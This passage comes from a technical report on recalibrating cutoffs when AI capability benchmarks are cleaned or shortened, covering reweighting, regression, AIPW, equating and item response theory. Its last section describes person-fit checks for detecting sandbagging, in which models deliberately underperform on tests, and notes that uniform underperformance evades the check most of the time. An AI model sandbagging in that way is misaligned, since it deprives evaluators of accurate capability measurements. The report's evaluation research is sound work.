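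They applied this method to the results of 114 models on seven multiple-choice and preference benchmarks. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong answer keys. The method flagged 874 questions, of which 81% had wrong keys or no single best answer. About 3% of the unflagged questions had the same faults. Out of roughly 19,000 questions, the method therefore found about 700 faulty ones and missed about 550. It also flagged more than 160 sound ones, so evaluators shouldn't remove questions just because the method flagged them.

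These figures are less independent than they look, because GPT-5.4 labeled answer keys as wrong by combining the judgments of several strong models. A low ceiling can also mean that a question is too hard for every current model, and removing such questions would take away the evidence that matters most for a cutoff. Agent benchmarks also rarely have enough results for this method. Aggarwal and colleagues had eight agents, not 114.

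The method has the same bias as a failure audit. It finds questions on which strong models disagree with the key, so removing them raises strong models' scores. The method misses a task that accepts every answer, because such a task produces no disagreement. Land and Bikel left 1,685 questions out of the fit because all the generative models gave the same answer, which in most cases matched the key.

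Removed questions can still help detect leaks, because a model that often agrees with wrong answer keys may have seen them. Land and Bikel tested reward models, which are trained to score other models' answers. One agreed with 78% of the detected errors, compared with 38% for similar models. They can't tell whether it had trained on the benchmark's data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

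Human review can considerably change an automated list of faulty tasks. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released a month later after human review, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

### Cleaning the 200 tasks

The audit of the 200 tasks should cover both passes and failures, and the reviewers shouldn't know which models passed a task until they have judged it. If there is only enough money to review 100 tasks, the evaluator should choose them at random. Suppose the reviewers find 10 tasks that reject correct answers and 5 that accept wrong ones. The other 85 are a random sample of the benchmark's valid tasks, so the evaluator can use them alone, though the smaller set has a larger sampling error. Keeping the unreviewed 100 as well would add about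 15 faulty tasks.

If the reviewers can check all 200 tasks and remove 15, the evaluator should finalize the list, with a reason for each removal, before the new model runs. A later change can reverse a close verdict. A model that passes 130 of the remaining 185 tasks scores 70.3% and reaches a 70% cutoff. If the developer then finds faults in two tasks that the model passed, the score drops to 128 out of 183, or 69.9%, which clears the model. The faults may be real, but the developer had a reason to look for them among the passes. The evaluator should save these removals for the next version of the list and report the current verdict both with and without them.

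Memorisation filters can't follow this rule exactly, because the evidence comes from the new model's solutions. The evaluator can still set the detection method in advance, along with the probability of memorisation at which a task is removed, and report whether the verdict changes at stricter or looser settings.

Finally, the evaluator should rescore the older models on the cleaned set. These scores will also help with any later conversion of the cutoff. If tasks were only removed, the evaluator can recalculate scores from the saved results for each task. If a grader was repaired, the saved answers have to be regraded, and if a task was rewritten, the models have to be run on it again. Suppose a reference model passed 140 of the 200 original tasks, failing all 10 that reject correct answers and passing all 5 that accept wrong ones. It then passed 135 of the 185 valid tasks, or 73%. If a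 new model scores 71% on the valid tasks, comparing that with the reference model's old score of 70% would wrongly rank the new model higher.

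## Recalibrating by estimating the full-benchmark score

Once the task list is final, an evaluator can use a reduced benchmark without changing the cutoff. The evaluator runs the new model on some of the tasks, estimates what it would have scored on the full benchmark, and compares the estimate with the original 70% cutoff. Estimation methods differ mainly in how much they rely on the results of earlier models.

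### Reweighting by group

The simplest estimate relies on no other models. Suppose the evaluator runs all 60 medium and 40 hard tasks in the running example, but only 20 of the 100 easy ones, drawn at random. Model A passes 36 medium tasks, 9 hard ones and 19 of the 20 easy ones. Its raw pass rate is 64 out of 120, or 53.3%, because easy tasks now make up a sixth of the set instead of half. Giving each group its original weight corrects this:

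estimate = 0.5 × 19/20 + 0.3 × 36/60 + 0.2 × 9/40 = 0.70

The drawback is that the estimate now depends heavily on a few easy tasks. Each of the 20 moves it by 2.5 points, while a medium or hard task moves it by 0.5. If model A had failed one more easy task, its estimate would have been 67.5% and the evaluator would have cleared it. The standard error of 19 out of 20 is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 20), or 4.9 points, and half of that, 2.4 points, carries over to the estimate. Because the 20 tasks come from a pool of only 100, the correct figure is 2.2.

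This margin covers only the error from sampling the easy tasks, not the variation between runs. For the model at the cutoff in the earlier Rasch example, the two sources of error together come to 3.6 points, compared with 2.6 for running all 200 tasks once. Sampling therefore adds about one point of error while requiring 40% fewer attempts.

The standard error formula wrongly gives zero if the model passes all 20 easy tasks. A model that fails 12 of the 100 easy tasks would still pass all of a random 20 about 6% of the time, and its estimate would then be 6 points too high. This error is in the safer direction when the cutoff is a rule-out, because the estimate can't understate the model's result on the easy group.

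Reweighting only requires the evaluator to choose items randomly within each group. Poor difficulty labels increase the margin of error, but the estimate is still correct on average.

An evaluator can't reweight a group of tasks that has no results, because there is no pass rate to multiply by the group's weight. An evaluator who runs only the medium and hard tasks might rescale their weights to 0.6 and 0.4 so that they add up to 1. For model A this gives 45%, which assumes that it would pass 45% of the easy tasks, when it actually passes 95%. Without any easy results, the evaluator has to use bounds or information from other models.

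### Regression on earlier models' results

Regression borrows that information by looking for a pattern in the reference models. In the simplest version, which Ndzomga used, an analyst fits a line that converts subset scores into full scores. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, use a more flexible version that gives each of the n tasks in the subset its own coefficient:

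predicted full score = constant + c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2 + ... + c_n x_n

Here x_1 is 1 if the model passed the first task and 0 if not. A task gets a large coefficient if the reference models that passed it tended to have high full scores. With 50 tasks and only about 60 reference models, an ordinary fit would pick up many chance patterns. Zhang and colleagues therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.

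Regression assumes that the pattern among the reference models also holds for the new one. This is reasonable for a model that resembles them, but it can fail badly for a stronger one. Suppose a filter has left only the 100 easy tasks of the running example, and the two reference models are both weak. One passes 50% of the easy tasks and scores 28.9% on the full benchmark, and the other passes 73.1% and scores 45.6%. (These figures come from the Rasch model, with abilities of -2 and -1.) A straight line through the two points predicts a full score of 65% for a model that passes every easy task, so no model's predicted score could reach the 70% cutoff. Yet a model with an ability of 2 passes 98% of the easy tasks and scores 86% on the full benchmark. The line fails because once a model passes nearly all the easy tasks, its further gains come on harder tasks, which are not in the subset.

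Methods that use weaker models' results also tend to pull a strong model's estimate down towards theirs. One simple baseline in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) adds five imaginary results to the new model's sample, with the reference models' average pass rate. If the new model passes 15 of 20 tasks and the reference average is 40%, the estimate is (15 + 2) / (20 + 5), or 68%, instead of 75%. This usually makes estimates from small samples more accurate, because unusually high scores are often partly luck. But it would also lower the estimate for the first model whose true score is above a 70% threshold, and an estimate of 68% would lead the evaluator to judge that model below the threshold. The penalty in ridge regression has a similar effect, since smaller coefficients keep predictions closer to the reference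 models' average.

### Correcting a random sample with predictions

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) uses predictions more cautiously. Zhang and colleagues took it from statistical work on missing data, where James Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky developed it in the 1990s. The "propensity" is the chance that the evaluator runs a given task, and each result counts in inverse proportion to it. In the reweighting of model A, each easy task had a one-in-five chance of being run, so each easy result counted five times as much as a medium or hard one. A task with no chance of being run would need an infinite weight, so an empty group can't be reweighted.

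In a plain random sample every task has the same chance, so the weights are equal and only the "augmented" part is new. The analyst fits a separate regression for the new model, which predicts whether it passes a task from how the reference models did on the same task. The fit uses the n tasks that the new model has attempted, and the analyst then calculates predictions for all N tasks on the full benchmark. The estimate is

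estimate = sample mean + (1 - n/N) × (mean prediction on unrun tasks - mean prediction on run tasks)

Suppose the evaluator runs 50 of the 200 tasks and the new model passes 62% of those 50. The predictions average 0.58 on the 50 tasks and 0.66 on the other 150. The estimate is 0.62 + 0.75 × (0.66 - 0.58) = 0.68. The correction adds 6 points because the predictions indicate that the sampled tasks happened to be slightly harder than the rest.

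The formula uses only the difference between the two averages. If every prediction were 10 points too low, both averages would fall by 10 points and the estimate would stay at 0.68. Because the evaluator picks which tasks to run at random, even useless predictions don't consistently make one average higher than the other. Poor predictions therefore make the correction less helpful, but they don't bias the estimate.

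That protection disappears if the evaluator chose the tasks by difficulty. If model A attempted only the 40 hard tasks, its sample mean would be 22.5%, and the correction would have to add the other 47.5 points. Any error in the predicted gap between hard tasks and the rest would carry over almost entirely into the estimate. AIPW therefore needs a random sample, or at least a known, nonzero chance of selection for every task.

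Good predictions can reduce the variance by a fraction of up to ρ² / (1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and actual results. With a correlation of 0.5 and a quarter of the tasks run, the variance falls by up to 20% and the standard error by up to about 11%, so the gain is modest even when the predictions are fairly good. If there are few results to fit, the analyst can simplify the regression. *Learning More from Less* (2026) replaces the reference models' separate results on each task with their average pass rate, and reports more reliable rankings when reference models are scarce.

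### What happens with stronger models

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 estimation methods on 19 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were sets of short questions for language models, and one tested image recognition. They had complete results for more than 80 models on each benchmark. Each method estimated a new model's full score from its results on only 50 tasks.

They ran the comparison in two ways. In one, they drew the new models at random from the same pool as the reference models. In the other, the reference models were the weakest half of the pool and the new models were the strongest 30%. They repeated each version 100 times. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods:

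| Method | Similar models, 50 tasks | Similar models, 200 tasks | Stronger models, 50 tasks | Stronger models, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Item response model | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

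For similar models, regression cut the error of a plain sample by more than a third. Searching 10,000 possible samples for the best one barely improved on that, so most of the gain came from learning the relation between subset and full scores rather than from selecting tasks carefully.

For stronger models, regression had about three times the error of the plain sample. Going from 50 to 200 tasks more than halved the plain sample's error but hardly helped regression, which was still off by 11.1 points because it had learned the wrong relation. AIPW was the only method with a lower average error than the plain sample, and it did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Its advantage was 0.6 points with 50 tasks and almost nothing with 200.

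An evaluator applying a cutoff is usually in the second situation, because the first model to reach the cutoff will be stronger than every reference model. If regression underestimates such a model's score by 13.6 points, a true full-benchmark score of 80% appears as about 66%, and the evaluator clears the model. The published errors are averages of absolute differences, so they don't show how often regression scored strong models too low. Underestimates are more likely than overestimates for these models, because regression pulls its estimates towards the reference models' average.

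The test may be harsher than most real cases because it leaves out the fifth of the models between the two groups, whereas a developer's new model is often only slightly better than its last one. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, repeated the test on seven sets of questions, drawing 30 reference models from either the bottom half or the bottom 70%, which leaves no gap below the top 30%. They report that the plain random sample beat every method except AIPW, both at estimating scores and at ranking models, and that AIPW's lead was within the margin of error.

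Zhang and colleagues also tested how the error grows as new models differ more from the reference models. On the image-recognition test, they fitted the regression to models with less than 80% accuracy. It worked well for new models in that range and became steadily worse above it. They also measured similarity by how often two models pass and fail the same tasks, beyond what their overall scores would produce by chance. For example, two models that each pass 70% of tasks would agree on 58% of them by chance. If they agree on 79%, which is halfway between 58% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. For nearly every method, including AIPW, the errors were larger for models that were less similar to the reference models, but the plain sample showed no such pattern.

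An evaluator could therefore spend the money on more random tasks instead. For stronger models, a plain random sample of 100 tasks had an average error of 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50. For models similar to the reference models, regression with 50 tasks had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a plain sample of 100. These averages don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that doubling the sample beats every method for similar models too. When a new model clearly falls within the range of the reference models, regression can reduce error more than doubling the number of tasks.

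### Estimates from agents' traces

An agent's trace gives more evidence than a pass or a failure, because it records the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the changes it made. In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, Johnson and Helm (2026) use the stored traces of earlier systems to predict a new system's score. For each task, a language model writes a short guide to what to look for in a trace, such as how the agent found the relevant code and whether it tested its change. It then summarises every trace under those headings. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers, which the researchers use to calculate how similarly any two systems work. They predict the new system's score from its position among the earlier ones.

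They tested this on 107 systems for SWE-bench Verified and 65 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, each time excluding every reference system built on the same family of models as the new one. With random tasks, the average errors in percentage points were:

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 5 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 20 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 5 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
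| Plain random sample | 17.5 | 8.2 | 16.4 | 7.3 |
| Item response model | 8.8 | 4.8 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| Traces only | 6.9 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Traces and item response model | 6.3 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

The traces help most when there is almost no other evidence. After one task on SWE-bench Verified, the combined method was off by 8.1 points, while guessing the average score of the reference systems was off by 13.9. With 20 tasks, adding traces reduced the item response model's error by only 0.5 points on one benchmark and 0.2 on the other, so most of the advantage over a plain sample came from the earlier systems' passes and failures. That advantage was large, since a plain sample would need roughly 70 tasks to match the combined method's error of 4.3 points.

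Johnson and Helm also held out single systems and whole scaffolds, but not the strongest systems. When they removed one family of models, they still had equally strong systems from other families for comparison, which would not be the case for a model at a new cutoff. Their results are therefore comparable to the first half of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where regression also did well. One practical obstacle is that a provider banned the researchers' account, apparently because summarising traces on this scale looked like an attempt to copy its model.

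*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses summaries of earlier agents' traces to help fit an item response model and choose which tasks to run. It then estimates a new agent's score mainly from which of those tasks the agent passes. With a tenth of the tasks, the average error over four versions of SWE-bench was 4.1 points, compared with 12.6 to 28.7 points for seven older methods based on item response theory.

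Those older methods are a weak standard of comparison, and Duan and colleagues don't report the error of a plain random sample. It can be calculated from the number of tasks, and is largest for an agent that passes half of them:

| Benchmark | Tasks run | Error reported by Duan and colleagues | Largest expected error of a plain random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 30 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
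| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 73 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| SWE-bench (original) | 229 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The method probably beats a random sample on the three smaller benchmarks. But on the original SWE-bench, with 229 tasks, a random sample would be about twice as accurate. The method had only 14 agents to learn from on that benchmark, and its errors don't shrink reliably as the number of tasks grows.

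Removing the traces from the model that selects the tasks raised the average error from 4.1 to 5.4 points. Choosing the most informative tasks without balancing their difficulty raised it to 17.6 points. Duan and colleagues divided the agents into four groups and tested each group with a model fitted to the other three. They did not hold out the strongest agents, so this study also does not show how the method would perform at a new cutoff.

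Work on ordinary question sets has the same gap. Krumdick and colleagues fitted their methods to 55 language models and tested them on 10 others, chosen at random. With 64 questions from one benchmark, regression was off by 4.3 points, an item response model with selected questions by 3.9, and the sample mean with five imaginary results added by 5.0. These differences are small, and the results give little evidence of how accurate the methods would be for a model outside the range of the 55 used for fitting.

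Traces may eventually be more useful where pass rates no longer separate models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes the problem of estimating a new model's capability from its traces on a benchmark that has become too easy. The method needs reference models of known capability, so a model more capable than all of them would raise the same difficulty.

### Choosing an estimate for the 200 tasks

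For a rule-out on the 200 tasks, the evaluator should start with a random sample from every difficulty group and reweight it. If per-task results are available for many reference models, the evaluator can also apply AIPW within the groups, for example to check whether the 20 sampled easy tasks were harder than the other 80. The correction should be small. If it moves the estimate by many points, the evaluator should look at how the tasks were drawn before trusting the correction.

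Regression is useful when the new model is clearly within the range of the reference models, as cheaper or smaller versions of existing models often are. Ndzomga's predictions were much weaker for unfamiliar scaffolds, which is a reason to require the same kind of scaffold too. An evaluator can't use the regression's prediction to confirm that a model is within the range, because that prediction may be too low for the models that matter. The plain or reweighted sample gives an independent check. If the sample estimate is 74% and the regression estimate is 63%, the evaluator should not clear the model based on the regression.

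Before relying on any method that uses reference models, the evaluator can test it on those models. With 20 reference models, the evaluator could fit the method to the weakest 10 and estimate the scores of the strongest 6. *BayesAME* (2026) similarly tests on the 10 best models and discards the next 20% to create a gap. If the method does worse than a plain random sample in this test, the evaluator has no reason to trust it with a model stronger than all 20.

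## Recalibrating by putting both task sets on one scale

An evaluator can convert the cutoff instead of estimating what a new model would have scored on the full benchmark. This means finding the score on the reduced benchmark that is equivalent to 70% on the full one. The conversion requires only the reference models' results, so the evaluator can set the new cutoff before running the new model.

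### Equating two versions of a test

Examination boards have to solve this problem whenever they issue a new version of a test, because no two sets of questions are equally hard. Their solution is called equating, and the standard textbook on it is *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* (2014) by Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan. In the simplest design, one group of people takes both versions. Reference models fit this design without extra runs, since a model that has run the full benchmark has also run every subset of it.

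Linear equating treats two scores as equivalent if they lie the same number of standard deviations from the group's average:

new cutoff = subset average + (subset SD / full SD) × (old cutoff - full average)

The same formula works for any two sets of tasks that the same models have run. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 250 tasks that involve finding and repairing security flaws. Of these tasks, 100 are public and 150 are private. The agents averaged 55.0% on the public tasks and 54.3% on the private ones, with standard deviations of 9.4 and 9.6 points. A cutoff of 50% on the public tasks therefore corresponds to about 49% on the private ones.

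Even here, where the two sets contain the same kind of work at nearly the same difficulty, the conversion doesn't hold for every agent. Hy4 Preview scored 52.0% on the public tasks and 44.2% on the private ones, so it is above one cutoff and below the other. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score moved the other way, from 41.5% to 47.8%. Much of this could be chance, because a different choice of 100 tasks can easily shift a score by 4 points. Equating, like any other conversion, doesn't remove these differences for individual agents.

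Equipercentile equating matches ranks instead of averages. If 15 of 20 reference models score below 70% on the full benchmark, the new cutoff is the subset score that 15 of the 20 fall below. This method can fit a curved relation between the two scores, but it needs more data, since each of 20 models accounts for five percentile points. It also can't determine a unique cutoff when every reference model scores below the old one, because any subset score above the highest on record would satisfy the rule.

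Equated scores are interchangeable only if both versions measure the same ability with similar reliability, meaning that a model's position among the others would be about equally repeatable on either version. The conversion should also be the same whichever group of test-takers the analyst uses. When two tests don't meet these conditions, testers use the more cautious term "linking".

A short, hard version of a benchmark often meets the conditions only in part, because its cutoff can mark the same ability as the old one but separate systems less reliably. In the running example, the Rasch model predicts that a system exactly at the old cutoff passes 20% of the 40 hard tasks on average, so the new cutoff would be 8 passes. A weaker system with an ability of 0 would average 61% on the full benchmark. On a single run of all 200 tasks, it would reach the old cutoff of 70% by luck about once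 in a thousand attempts. On the 40 hard tasks, it would reach the new cutoff about one time in ten.

The evaluator also has to check whether the hard tasks measure the same ability as the rest. Longer tasks may depend on planning or memory in a way that short repairs don't. A low correlation between the hard tasks and the full benchmark is ambiguous evidence of such a difference because, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out, tests correlate only if the difficulty of their items produces enough variation among the test-takers. If every reference model passes one or two of the 40 hard tasks, the correlation will be low even if one ability determines performance on the whole benchmark.

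A more useful check is to fit the conversion separately for different groups of reference models, such as models with different scaffolds. Models A and B from the earlier example both score 70% on the full benchmark, but without the easy tasks A scores 45% and B scores 52%. If one scaffold's models mostly resemble A and another's mostly resemble B, the evaluator needs a separate cutoff for each scaffold, or should use the lower cutoff for both when ruling out a capability.

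### Converting a cutoff with item response theory

Item response theory can convert a cutoff even when no reference model is close to it. Educational testers call the method true-score equating, and it has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every task on the full benchmark from the reference models' passes and failures.
2. Find the ability at which the expected pass rate on the full benchmark equals the old cutoff. The expected pass rate is the average, over all the tasks, of the chance that the Rasch formula gives.
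3. Calculate the expected pass rate on the remaining tasks at that ability. This is the recalibrated cutoff.

With the earlier difficulties of -2, 0 and 2 in the running example, a model at the 70% cutoff has an ability of 0.61 and passes 65% of the medium tasks and 20% of the hard ones. Without the easy tasks, its expected pass rate is:

0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 20% = 47%

The evaluator who drops the easy tasks should therefore lower the cutoff from 70% to 47%. The same calculation at other abilities gives:

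| Ability | Full benchmark | Medium and hard | Easy and medium | Hard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 46% | 18% | 56% | 5% |
| 0 | 61% | 35% | 74% | 12% |
| 0.61 | 70% | 47% | 83% | 20% |
| 1.83 | 84% | 70% | 93% | 46% |

The last row shows what would happen if the evaluator removed the easy tasks but kept the 70% cutoff. To reach the cutoff, a model would need an ability of 1.83, which corresponds to 84% on the full benchmark.

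The relation between full and reduced scores in the table is curved, so a straight line can misplace the cutoff. Suppose the evaluator uses linear equating with two reference models, with abilities of -1 and 0. The line through their scores gives a new cutoff of 44% instead of the Rasch model's 47%, because scores on the medium and hard tasks rise faster as models improve. A model would reach 44% with a full score of 68%, so the error is small and on the safe side for a rule-out. If the evaluator drops the hard tasks instead, the relation bends the other way. The line then gives a cutoff of 83.6%, while the Rasch model gives 82.5%, so models with full scores between 70% and 71% would be wrongly cleared. Both errors grow as the cutoff moves further beyond the reference models' scores.

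Item response theory can also connect two versions of a benchmark when the owner has rewritten some tasks, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so separate fits to the old and new versions will generally have different zero points. The analyst can align them using the unchanged tasks. If the average difficulty of those tasks is 0.2 in the old fit and 0.7 in the new one, the analyst subtracts 0.5 from every ability and difficulty in the new fit. An ability of 0.61 then means the same in both, provided that those tasks really are unchanged and nobody has leaked them in the meantime.

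Researchers disagree about whether to add a slope for each task to the Rasch formula, as Land and Bikel did. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that slopes varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all eight. Truong and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers from the fit and found that adding slopes didn't improve predictions of the hidden answers. They suggest that their 172 models were too few to estimate the slopes well. Predicting hidden answers is closer to what an evaluator needs than testing whether slopes are equal, and an evaluator with 20 reference models has far fewer than that study did, so the Rasch model is the sensible starting point.

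The choice may not matter much when the evaluator keeps a broad mix of tasks. If the hard tasks in the running example had a slope of 0.5 instead of 1, the cutoff for the medium and hard tasks together would rise from 47% to 48%, while the cutoff for the hard tasks alone would rise from 20% to 31%.

### Evidence from language models

Truong and colleagues offer some support for using a single scale. They fitted one ability per language model across 22 question sets and used it to predict whether hidden answers were correct. The fit gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% of the time, compared with 87% when each model had a separate ability for each question set. Guessing would give 50%. One number per model therefore predicted nearly as well as 22. However, most of the accuracy came from knowing which questions were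 hard, and there were a thousand times more questions than models. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the models' abilities, which a cutoff depends on.

A single scale fits safety benchmarks poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that look harmful, and tell the truth. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, and three factors explained 77%. Models that did well on two of the benchmarks for refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on the benchmark for answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations of -0.67 to -0.77).

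These benchmarks measure models' behavior more than their capabilities, so the result doesn't directly apply to a coding benchmark. But the same mixture can occur within one set of questions. The research institute Ai2 reports that WildJailbreak contains harmful prompts, which are mostly associated with safety, and harmless ones, which are more closely associated with general reasoning. If an evaluator drops most of one kind, the average measures something different, and converting the cutoff can't correct for that.

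*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, is the closest study to a real capability threshold. It applies item response theory to tests of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers conclude that many tasks are no longer informative, but that some still separate the newest models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real risks. An evaluator could therefore drop the uninformative tasks and lose little information, but would have to convert the cutoff to fit the remaining tasks.

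None of these studies converted a cutoff and then checked whether the models above the original cutoff were also above the converted one. An evaluator can check this with the reference models by estimating task difficulties from the weaker half, then testing whether the converted cutoff classifies the stronger half the same way as the original.

### Adaptive testing

Once every task has a difficulty on a common scale, models no longer need to attempt the same tasks. In an adaptive test, software chooses each task according to how the model has done so far. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted each question's difficulty and slope to the results of 102 language models. Its method estimates a new model's ability, gives it the unused question that is most informative at that ability, updates the estimate and repeats. The next question is usually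 harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

They tested this on six models at many stages of training. To see whether the results meant anything beyond one benchmark, they used them to predict each model's rank on a different benchmark for the same ability. The table gives the average error in ranks:

| Method | 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, pass rate | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
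| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

With 10 questions, switching from pass rates to abilities reduced the error more than choosing questions adaptively did, but with 500 questions neither helped much. Adaptive selection also picked fewer faulty questions. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, a random selection of 100 contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while an adaptive selection contained 0.01. Questions with wrong answer keys tend to have low slopes, so the software rarely picks them.

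Studies of safety benchmarks found similar savings for very short tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated full scores on three benchmarks with 18 to 34% less error when they used about ten adaptive questions instead of ten random ones. But with 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues reproduced full-benchmark rankings at no more than a fifth of the cost on benchmarks where a close match was possible. As with Ndzomga's results, accurate rankings don't guarantee that a score falls on the right side of a cutoff.

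After an adaptive test, an evaluator has to compare the model's ability, rather than its pass rate, with the cutoff. The software gives every model tasks that the model passes about half the time, so a weak model and a strong one may both score 50%. In the running example, the evaluator checks whether the new model's ability is above or below 0.61.

Adaptive testing also lets the evaluator stop early. Hofmann and colleagues stopped when the estimate was precise enough to separate neighbouring models, which took from about 20 to more than 80 questions. To check a model against the cutoff of 0.61, the evaluator can stop once the estimated ability is two standard errors away from it. A model with an ability of 2, which would score 86% on the full benchmark, might need only ten or so well-chosen tasks, while one with an ability of 1, which would score 75%, could need nearly all 200.

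The savings are less attractive for agents than for question sets, because choosing tasks one at a time means running them one after another, and a single agent task can take hours. Choosing them in batches of 10 or 20 would keep most of the benefit and let the evaluator run the tasks in each batch in parallel. The evidence for this use is also thin, because Hofmann and colleagues studied models during training, most of them with about 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the systems developers test against capability thresholds.

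### Doubts about the fitted scale

Everything so far assumes that the estimated difficulties are roughly right. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this by simulation in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. They generated artificial results from known abilities and difficulties, modelled on six benchmarks, and checked how well four estimation tools recovered those abilities and difficulties under 18,000 conditions. Traditional tools sometimes couldn't handle benchmarks with a very large number of questions. Faster tools could, but they gave unreliable rankings and difficulties when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. The artificial data followed the equations of item response theory exactly. Real models' results don't, so estimates based on them could be less accurate.

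Few AI benchmarks have enough published results to avoid this problem. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of evaluation results, has 69 models' answers to individual questions on the science test GPQA Diamond, and answers from 46 and 55 models on two other tests. Many developers publish only averages, which can't be used to estimate how difficult each item is. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for every item.

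With few reference models, the estimate of a single task's difficulty is very uncertain. If eight models attempt a task once each and about half of them pass, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 0.7, which is more than a third of the distance between the medium and hard tasks in the running example. With 69 models, it is about 0.24. Many of these errors cancel out when the evaluator averages over 100 tasks chosen in advance. But using the same fit to choose the "best" tasks causes regression to the mean, as a difficulty filter does.

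Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their set of models in half. They picked the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in one half, then estimated those questions' slopes again in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the second estimates were only 28% as steep as the first. Adding mild assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%. The researchers recommend such assumptions as standard practice for AI benchmarks.

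Related models reduce the effective sample size. Of the 192 models in that study, 36 come from Alibaba, and many of those are variants of each other. If the whole family fails a task because of a gap in its shared training data, the fit will overestimate the task's difficulty for other models. Models also tend to have similar abilities, with few at the top. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Benchmarks?* that the usual assumption of normally distributed abilities doesn't always hold for language models. To check for the influence of related models, the evaluator can repeat the conversion, leaving out one developer's models each time. If the new cutoff moves by several points, the difficulty estimates depend too much on one family.

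Tasks that no reference model passes are the most serious problem for a capability threshold. Hofmann and colleagues explain that their fit gives all such tasks effectively the same maximum difficulty, so it can't separate a task that the next model will solve from one that will remain out of reach for years. These tasks are common on hard benchmarks. On CWE-bench, all 11 agents failed 20 of the 250 tasks in all four attempts.

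Suppose that 20 of the 40 hard tasks in the running example are unsolved. The evaluator could assume that they are as hard as the other 20, in which case the earlier cutoffs apply. Or the evaluator could assume that a model at the cutoff would fail all of them:

| Tasks kept | Cutoff if the unsolved tasks resemble the other hard ones | Cutoff if a model at 70% fails them all |
|---|---|---|
| Medium and hard | 47% | 46% |
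| Hard only | 20% | 11% |

The assumption makes almost no difference while the 60 medium tasks remain. For the hard tasks alone, it nearly halves the cutoff, from 20% to 11%. If the evaluator used 20% and the unsolved tasks were impossible for such models, the evaluator could clear a model with a full score of almost 78%. For a rule-out on the hard tasks, the evaluator should therefore use 11%, and fit the difficulties again once a model solves some of the 20 unsolved tasks.

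Truong and colleagues trained a model to predict a question's difficulty from its text, which worked about as well as estimating it from models' answers. This could in principle supply difficulties for unsolved tasks. But they removed questions that every model answered the same way, so they never tested the predictions on questions that no model could answer.

Finally, a scale that works for earlier models may not fit a new one. The person-fit check compares a model's passes and failures with those expected at its estimated ability. If a model fails many easy tasks but passes hard ones, it fits poorly, and the evaluator should not trust the converted cutoff for that model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used person-fit to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently during a test. They instructed models to do this, and set the check so that it falsely flagged 10%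 of normal models. It caught at least 80% of cases in which the model changed its behaviour on only some questions. A model that underperforms evenly on every task looks like an ordinary model of lower ability, and the check caught only 35% of cases in which the model changed its behaviour on all questions.

### Human time as the scale

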